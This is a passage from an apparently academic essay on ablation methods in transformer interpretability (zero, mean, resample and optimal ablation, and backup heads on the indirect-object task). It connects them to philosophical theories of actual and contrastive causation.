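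Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and used it to grade three automatic search methods, all based on resampling. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score individual connections and graded all three against the resampling circuit. Each method then recovered that circuit perfectly.

Their explanation is that the ablation method partly determines the task. They illustrate this with indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the salt to" (the right answer is "Ann"). Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if they take it for granted that a name comes next and want to know how the model picks the right one. On this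 view the two methods' results don't conflict, but a paper that reports only "the circuit for this task" leaves out which version of the task it studied.

### Comparisons on the same model and task

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made an early systematic comparison of ways to corrupt the input, but did not test zero or mean ablation. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts about facts, corrupted the subject of each prompt, and then restored the normal activations of a few MLP blocks at a time to see which ones brought back the answer. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher, across different numbers of restored layers, than when they swapped in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower.

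Noise may put the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and evidence from the name task in GPT-2 small supports this. The heads that copy the correct name to the output normally give that name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. So the noise did more than remove information about which name was correct.

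Miller and colleagues tested a published circuit for the name task by ablating everything outside it. The researchers who found the circuit had used mean ablation, and the circuit had preserved 87% of the normal gap between the logits of the two names. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than the mean when Miller and colleagues ablated whole components, but the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated individual connections. The score also rose steadily as they used more prompts to compute the mean, so the term "mean ablation" alone does not fully specify the test.

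Li and Janson compared the methods one component at a time, again on the name task in GPT-2 small. They also introduced optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with whatever constant keeps the network's predictions closest to normal on average. The first column of numbers below, calculated from their median ratios, shows how much each method disrupts the predictions relative to optimal ablation. The second shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

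| Method | Disruption relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

Zero ablation therefore changes the order of importance as well as the size of the effects. Li and Janson explain the differences between ablation methods by separating two kinds of damage. An ablation deletes information about the input, but the replacement value can also mislead later components, which they call "spoofing", for example by making them process the input as if it were a different one. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component conveys about the particular input, so if one of them does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from its replacement value.

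This is a good argument against treating the whole zero-ablation effect as a measure of the component's contribution. Optimal ablation also avoids the problem of labels. It selects the constant using only the network's predictions, so renaming the activations one-to-one also renames the best constant, as long as the same range of activations is available. However, the constant can still supply information about the task as a whole. If almost every prompt in the reference set had the same answer, a constant might provide that answer, and the component that normally produces it would look unimportant.

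*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability techniques, includes a later version of optimal ablation that starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps to minimise the model's error on the task. Li and Janson instead minimise the departure from the model's normal predictions. The two methods can produce different constants when a component makes the model worse at the task.

The choice between zero and mean ablation still affects which circuits researchers find. In *TinySQL* (2025), where models turn questions into database queries, circuits found with zero ablation recovered significantly more performance than random circuits. Mean ablation produced smaller circuits that did about as well as random ones, which *TinySQL* interprets as a sign of weaker causal validity. Another possible explanation is that mean ablation preserves whatever is the same across the queries, so even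 a random circuit performs fairly well.

Other recent studies find that the choice of replacement value makes little difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that picks up from examples that every sum should be one too high, so that 3 + 3 gives 7. When a certain group of heads was ablated, the share of answers that were one too high fell to 0% and the share of ordinary answers rose to 100%, whether the heads' activations were replaced with zeros, with their means, or with activations from a matching prompt with ordinary sums. Because these scores are at the two ends of the scale, they can't reveal smaller differences between the methods.

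Li and Subramani made the broadest comparison, using five models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks that include arithmetic, logic and science questions. They ablated each task's circuit, first with zeros and then with means, and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the losses under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97. They also compared ablating a circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. For circuits found by one method, the extra loss from ablating the circuit, as a fraction of normal accuracy, averaged 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. For circuits found by another method, it averaged 0.11 with zeros and 0.14 with means.

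The agreement was weaker for circuits of individual neurons, where the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. In one model, Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 17.9 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons when the replacement value was zero, and by 29.3 points more when it was the mean. Both results support the claim that the neurons are specific to their task, but they give different estimates of how specific they are.

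These results are compatible with the much larger gaps that Li and Janson found. Li and Janson ablated one component at a time and measured any change in the predictions, while Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits and counted correct answers. Once an ablation does enough damage to make an answer wrong, a worse replacement value doesn't change how that answer is counted. The agreement also depends on how training happened to divide constants among the components. Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary, since nothing makes it a neutral state for a component.

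Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use two replacement values for the outputs of heads. They gave a 410-million-parameter Pythia model long strings of the letters B and C, and measured how the gap between two answer words' logits changed when the counts went from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. They then looked for heads where setting the outputs to zero removed this change and replacing them with their average from the opposite count reproduced it.

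When the Cs came first, a search that used both tests chose 12 heads that removed 66% of the change and reproduced 76% of it. A search that used only sensitivity to ablation chose 12 that removed 70% and reproduced 65%. Relying on one test can therefore change which heads a search selects, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the replacement value because the tests measure different things.

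Their design also makes zero ablation less sensitive to shifts. In the worked example, the outputs on the two inputs differ by 4, and replacing the activation on both inputs with the same constant, whatever its value, reduces the difference to 0. The constant's value affects such a comparison only when it changes how other components respond to the inputs.

When two replacement values lead to different circuits, the mechanisms behind them may not be different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, drawing the tokens from common or rare vocabulary. The circuits contained different connections, even across repeated extractions with the same kind of tokens. Yet in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the vocabulary conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits'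 performance. A comparison of replacement values should therefore show that circuits from different values differ more than circuits from repeated runs with a single value. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often don't explicitly state their replacement value or reference set.

### When a backup takes over

An ablation can also understate a component's role, whatever the replacement value, because another component may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this behaviour and described it as surprising, since it protects a model against damage that never happens in normal use.

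Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for removed heads on the name task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. The correct name's logit exceeds the other name's by 2.57 normally and by 2.29 with all three heads removed. Eight backup heads offset most of the loss, and their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

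This closely resembles preemption, which Hitchcock's stricter definition handles by holding the backup at its actual value. Gong and colleagues did the same in the network, removing the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their outputs in the intact model. Freezing the backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85, three times the loss without freezing. This method still requires a baseline for the name movers, but not for the frozen heads, whose replacement values are their own actual activations.

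To explain why backups are hard to find, Gong and colleagues use a toy network. Let q be 1 if the main components are present and b be 1 if the backup is active. The strength of the output is

- q + (1 - q) × b

In the intact network, q, b and the output are all 1. Removing q or b alone leaves the output at 1, and removing both brings it to 0. For values of 0 and 1, the formula is "q or b", which is the model of the two simultaneous throws. This three-variable model doesn't show that b is a backup rather than an equal contributor. That information is in the product (1 - q) × b, the backup's contribution to the output, which is 0 in the intact network. If we give this product its own variable, the model becomes one of preemption, as the model of the throws did when we added a variable for whether Billy's rock hits.

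The real heads are partly joint contributors and partly backups. A preempted backup contributes nothing to the actual outcome, but these eight heads already contribute 0.57 in the intact model. A yes-or-no model of causes cannot represent the proportions.

Removing an inactive backup from the intact network has no effect, so Gong and colleagues compare each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups. The best method they tested that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score dropped to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general.

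Compensation also occurs when the replacement is a natural activation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used resample ablation on individual heads, including those of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data. For many heads in the later layers, other parts of the model partly compensated for the ablation.

Some of this compensation comes from rescaling. A transformer normalises the residual stream before each component processes it, so removing one contribution can change the scale of all the others. Gong and colleagues tested this by fixing the scale at its normal value during the ablations. The effects of the known backups still grew by about 80% as much, and the score for identifying them rose to 0.983.

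## Which ablation claims are objective

A researcher who has run an ablation can describe the result in at least three ways:

- An effect claim: replacing activation a with r changes the output by this much.
- A contrastive claim: the activation's being a rather than r made the difference between this output and that one.
- An importance claim: this component caused the output, or is important for it.

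The component in the earlier example outputs twice its activation plus 1, and its activation on the given input is 6. Suppose the network answers "yes" if the output is above 8. Replacing 6 with 0 lowers the output by 12, and the activation being 6 rather than 0 made the difference between "yes" and "no". If we write 5 in place of 0 in these claims, both become false. The importance claim, that the component caused the network to answer "yes", includes no replacement value.

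### Effects that anyone can check

An effect claim answers a counterfactual query, which is the term *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses for a question about how an observed output would have differed under another intervention. We can answer such a question about a network by running the network again. Two researchers who use the same weights, input, component and r will get the same number, apart from rounding, whatever they think about defaults. Renaming the activations doesn't change the number either, as long as we rename r with them.

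Researchers often report an average effect instead of a single one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the reported figure as an average over a population of intervention tests, and says that this population is "not a new causal semantics". An average effect is therefore as objective as a single one, as long as the researcher specifies which tests were averaged.

An ablation result becomes a claim about a component's importance when its description omits the replacement value. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests a definite contrast by taking 250 prompts that include a negative instruction and substituting activations from a baseline run, one layer at a time. But it states the method's logic as "if replacing a component's activation changes behavior, that component is causally involved", which does not specify the replacement.

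We could read an importance claim to mean that some replacement changes the behaviour. The Halpern-Pearl definitions similarly require only that some change to the candidate cause prevents the outcome. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the 2015 version to networks. On this reading an importance claim is objective but gives us very little information, because an activation can be any number, and an extreme enough value in almost any component will outweigh everything else in the residual stream. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's architecture.

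*Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* separates two notions of cause that philosophers have often conflated, one that ignores what is relevant or salient and one that takes it into account. The "some replacement" reading suits the first. A researcher who picks out a dozen heads from several hundred needs something closer to the second, and so needs a reason to allow some replacement values and not others.

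### Whether a component has a default state

Hall's account starts with the but-for test. For a neuron that either fires or stays silent, "if it had not fired" leaves one alternative. But for an activation of 6, "if it had not been 6" leaves every other number, so the account needs a default state to specify which one to use.

An attention head does not seem to have a default state. Its attention weights always sum to 1, so it always reads from some position, and the residual stream always contains something there. It is like a cell in Hall's automaton, whose neighbours always affect it. Even if nothing acts on a head when the network isn't running, the head then has no activation, which is different from having an activation of zero.

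A better candidate is the zero output of a ReLU unit. The unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias to get a total z, then outputs max(0, z). Whenever z is negative, the unit outputs 0 and contributes nothing to later layers, much like a dormant neuron in one of Hall's diagrams.

The unit's lowest output has a special status because it is the only value that a whole range of inputs produces. The number 0 has no special status, since we can shift the biases so that the lowest output becomes 3, for example. Replacing the activation with the lowest output is the same intervention in the original and shifted versions.

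Shifting a unit's input raises a more serious problem, because it can change the unit's default state. Under Hall's test, the default is what the unit would do if nothing acted on it, which need not be its lowest output. Let x be the input from earlier layers, and suppose z = x + 2. With no input, x is 0 and the unit outputs 2. If we rewrite the earlier layers to send x′ = x + 3 and change the bias to match, so that z = x′ - 1, the network gives the same answers as before. But with no input, x′ is now 0, so z is -1 and the unit outputs 0 instead of 2.

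Hall could reply that the bias also acts on the unit, like the steady outside stimulation in some of his diagrams. Without input or bias, z is 0 and the unit is silent in both versions. But it is at least as natural to treat the bias as part of the unit, since it sets how much stimulation the unit needs to fire. The network's equations fit both descriptions. In addition, many language models, including GPT-2, use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and these never give the same output across a range of inputs.

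Hall's account would also be hard to apply to backup heads. It deals with backups by returning starting conditions to their defaults, but a language model's starting conditions are the tokens of its prompt, and a token has no obvious default.

Hall could still be right about causation. If he is, and attention heads have no default states, then the claim that a head caused an output may have no definite truth value until someone specifies an alternative to the head's actual state.

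### Stating what is normal

On Halpern and Hitchcock's view, an importance claim is true or false relative to a normality ordering, which the researcher has to state and defend. The ablated run must be at least as normal as the actual one.

Applying Halpern and Hitchcock's account to a network raises a difficulty that their examples mostly avoid. Every component gets its activation from an equation, so with the input unchanged, any other value breaks that equation. If we strictly apply their assumption that variables typically obey their equations, every ablated run is less normal than the actual run, and no component counts as a cause of anything. A researcher would have to let typical values outweigh a broken equation, as they do for the assassin's backup.

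Suppose we rank activations by how often they occur, and a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 6 on the rest. We may then replace 6 with 0 but not 0 with 6, so the neuron's firing can count as a cause but its silence cannot, even if the answer depends on that silence. This seems reasonable for a neuron that detects something rare. It is less so for a component that does the same necessary job on every input, because under this ordering that component could never count as a cause.

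An ordering based on frequency does not justify mean ablation for this neuron, because its mean is 0.6, a value it never produces, while its most frequent value is 0. Anyone who defends the mean as the normal value needs some other standard. Norms of proper function are one candidate, but they are hard to apply to a component whose role emerged in training without anyone assigning it.

### What makes heads, neurons and features apt

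Blanchard and Schaffer would look first at the variables. Heads and neurons have a clear advantage because the architecture marks them off. Apart from some details of normalisation, we can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream without changing the network's behaviour, as long as we adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. "The fifth number in the stream" then refers to something different, but "the third head in layer 2" still refers to the same head. This makes heads and neurons well defined, but it doesn't show that they are the right parts to mention in an explanation.

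Researchers also use another program to find learned features, which are patterns in the activations that seem to represent something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* observes that interpretability research typically counts any meaningful, extractable information as a feature, without a strong commitment to an underlying factor that generates it. Such features can conflict with Blanchard and Schaffer's requirement that variables be distinct. If a program extracts 1,000 features from an activation of 100 numbers, the features cannot all vary independently, so some combinations of feature values correspond to no activation.

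McDonald does not apply her rule of Evident Mediation to networks, but it has surprising results there. If a model has variables for the residual stream and the output of an MLP block, and we add one neuron from inside the block, that neuron partially mediates between them, because the output also depends on the stream through the other neurons. The rule therefore requires us to include the neuron. The same is true of each neuron we consider next, until all of them are in the model. Similarly, a later head partially mediates between an earlier head and the output, because the earlier head's contribution also reaches the output directly.

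This is the right result for backup heads, which a model of the name movers ought to include. But it also means few published circuits are apt, since a circuit leaves out most of the network. McDonald could reply, as she did about the cue ball, that a component doesn't mediate if changes to the earlier component make no difference to it. But whether they make a difference depends on which changes we consider, so we still have to choose replacement values.

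Other writers on interpretability disagree about how strict the criteria for an explanation should be. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps, which favours fine detail. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic explanations are unique, and suggests either adopting stricter criteria or stating the explanation's practical goals explicitly. The second suggestion is close to Nappo's view that aptness depends partly on purpose.

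Even ideal variables need a range of possible values. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, illustrates this with a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory whose paint chips are all scarlet or cyan. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet chip, whether the chip's redness caused the peck depends on which colours the chip could have been. If we hold fixed what the factory makes, any red chip would have been scarlet, so the redness was a cause. If the chip could have been any colour, it might have been another shade of red, which the pigeon would have ignored.

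McDonald concludes that causation is real but not objective. She means that no causal structure is uniquely correct, but that once we fix the range of possibilities, what causes what is not up to us. A reference set of prompts seems to fix that range for a network, as the factory does for the pigeon. For example, if all the names in the set are capitalised and no other words are, we cannot tell whether a head responds to names or to capitals.

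### Naming the contrast

A causal claim can specify its own alternative instead of relying on a privileged one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes views that add an alternative to the effect, to the cause, or to both. Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) defends adding one to both, so that causal claims have the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". A rough test is whether e* would have happened if c* had.

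Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, gives the example of a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" leads to a crash, "local" to a slow arrival and "express" to a fast one. The switch is at "local", and the passengers arrive slowly. The switch's being at "local" caused them to arrive if the alternative is "broken", but not if the alternative is "express". Its being at "local" rather than "express" caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

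Lewis would say that the causes are the same whichever alternative we have in mind, and that the alternative affects only what is worth saying. Schaffer replies that it sounds false, not just irrelevant, to say that "local" rather than "express" caused the passengers to arrive. He contrasts this with Kierkegaard's madman, who keeps announcing that the earth is round, which everyone finds irrelevant but nobody is tempted to deny. Schaffer does not regard the argument as decisive, and one can adopt his way of stating claims without accepting his view of causation. Céspedes and Baumann (2022), in *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, argue that a context-sensitive view is compatible with both contrastive causation and the ordinary view that causation relates just two things.

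This removes one kind of disagreement about ablation. If one researcher finds a head important using zero ablation and another finds it unimportant using mean ablation, both can be right, because they have compared the actual activation with different alternatives. Schaffer admits that there is no obvious general procedure for recovering both contrasts from the context, so a reader who sees only "this head is important" may be unable to work out what the researcher meant unless the researcher states the alternatives.

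Naming the contrast doesn't tell us which one to choose, and Hitchcock thinks no choice is objectively correct. When a golfer slices a shot and it goes in anyway, the slice caused the hole-in-one relative to not swinging, but not relative to hitting the ball squarely. Sometimes a rule outside the causal facts determines which contrast to use. Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that courts in liability cases compare what the defendant did with a scenario in which the defendant acted lawfully.

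The question under study can also give a reason to choose one contrast over another for a network. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, alters prompts in two ways, swapping either the symbol of the correct option or its content. It notes, following Miller and colleagues, that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Someone who wants to know how the model keeps track of the letters has a good reason to swap the symbols, though neither contrast is more correct than the other.

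The problem therefore moves to the choice of contrast. This is still an improvement, because the choice is visible and anyone who prefers a different contrast can run that experiment without first settling which state is the default.

Redundancy is the first of two remaining limits. Suppose two components are both 1 on a normal prompt and both 0 on an altered one, and the network answers "yes" if at least one of them is 1. Copying one component's 1 into the altered run changes the answer from "no" to "yes", but copying its 0 into the normal run leaves the answer at "yes". The component, its two values and the two possible answers are the same in both experiments, yet only the first changes the answer. A contrastive claim must therefore also specify the state of the rest of the network. Schaffer is open to a version of his view that gives every event under consideration its own contrast, which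 would allow this.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, a component's sufficiency under patching and its necessity under ablation depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other without further assumptions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, accordingly treats sufficiency and necessity as separate questions and reserves zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of inputs.

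*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern of evidence that includes both patching restoring the behaviour and ablation destroying it. The advice is sensible, but as a strict requirement it would exclude both redundant components, just as Hitchcock's stricter definition excluded both simultaneous throws.

The second limit is that contrasts do not distinguish isomorphic models. In the antidote case each variable has only two values, so the only contrasts available are antidote rather than no antidote and survival rather than death. These correspond exactly to "throwing rather than not throwing" and "shattering rather than staying whole". Contrasts help with activations because an activation has many possible values and the importance claim leaves open which of them is the alternative. Anyone who thinks that the antidote and Billy's throw differ still needs defaults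 or better variables.

### Four safeguards

A researcher could try to justify an importance claim by showing that it does not depend on one choice of replacement value. The simplest way is to try several values and check whether the results agree, which is why Li and Subramani reran their main experiments with means. Agreement supports a claim about all the values tested, but it may only reflect where those values lie. In the example with an activation of 6, the component appears to raise the output if the replacement value is 0, 3 or 5, but to lower it if the value is anything above 6.

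*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* proposes a related check on how much of the effect any disturbance of the same size at the same place would produce. This guards against mistaking general damage for evidence of a specific role, but it requires a measure of size. If we multiply one number in an activation by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10, the network does the same thing, but two disturbances that were equal in size may no longer be equal.

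A second safeguard is to accept only results that stay the same when we rewrite the network in an equivalent form. This is a reasonable minimum, because a result that changes when we move a constant from one bias to another cannot be a fact about what the network does. Plain zero ablation often fails this test. Resampling passes it whichever prompt we copy activations from, but different prompts can still give opposite results, so the test can show that a replacement value is arbitrary without showing which of the others to use.

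Researchers could also avoid choosing r by reporting the output for every r. This works well when the component is a single number, because the result is a curve on which each reader can find the contrast they care about. Shifting the biases only moves the curve sideways. But most components are not single numbers. The output of one head in GPT-2 small can vary in 64 independent directions, so trying ten values in each would take 10⁶⁴ runs for a single prompt. In practice, researchers have to pick some directions or draw a sample, and that choice replaces the choice of r. Even a complete curve would describe the effect with the rest of the network in one particular state, so it could still miss a component that has a backup.

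The most popular safeguard is to use only values the network produces in normal use. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) uses resample ablation on the grounds that zeros and means take the model too far from possible activations. But values that are natural individually may still form an unnatural combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an activation from a clean prompt may be incompatible with the corrupted context into which we copy it. For example, if two heads always agree in normal use, replacing one head's output with an ordinary value that disagrees with the other's puts the network into a state it never normally reaches.

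We could rule out such combinations by changing only the prompt and letting the network run normally. But then several components change at once, so we can't attribute the effect to any one of them. We also can't use natural values to test whether the network needs something that stays the same on every prompt, such as the position information in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer.
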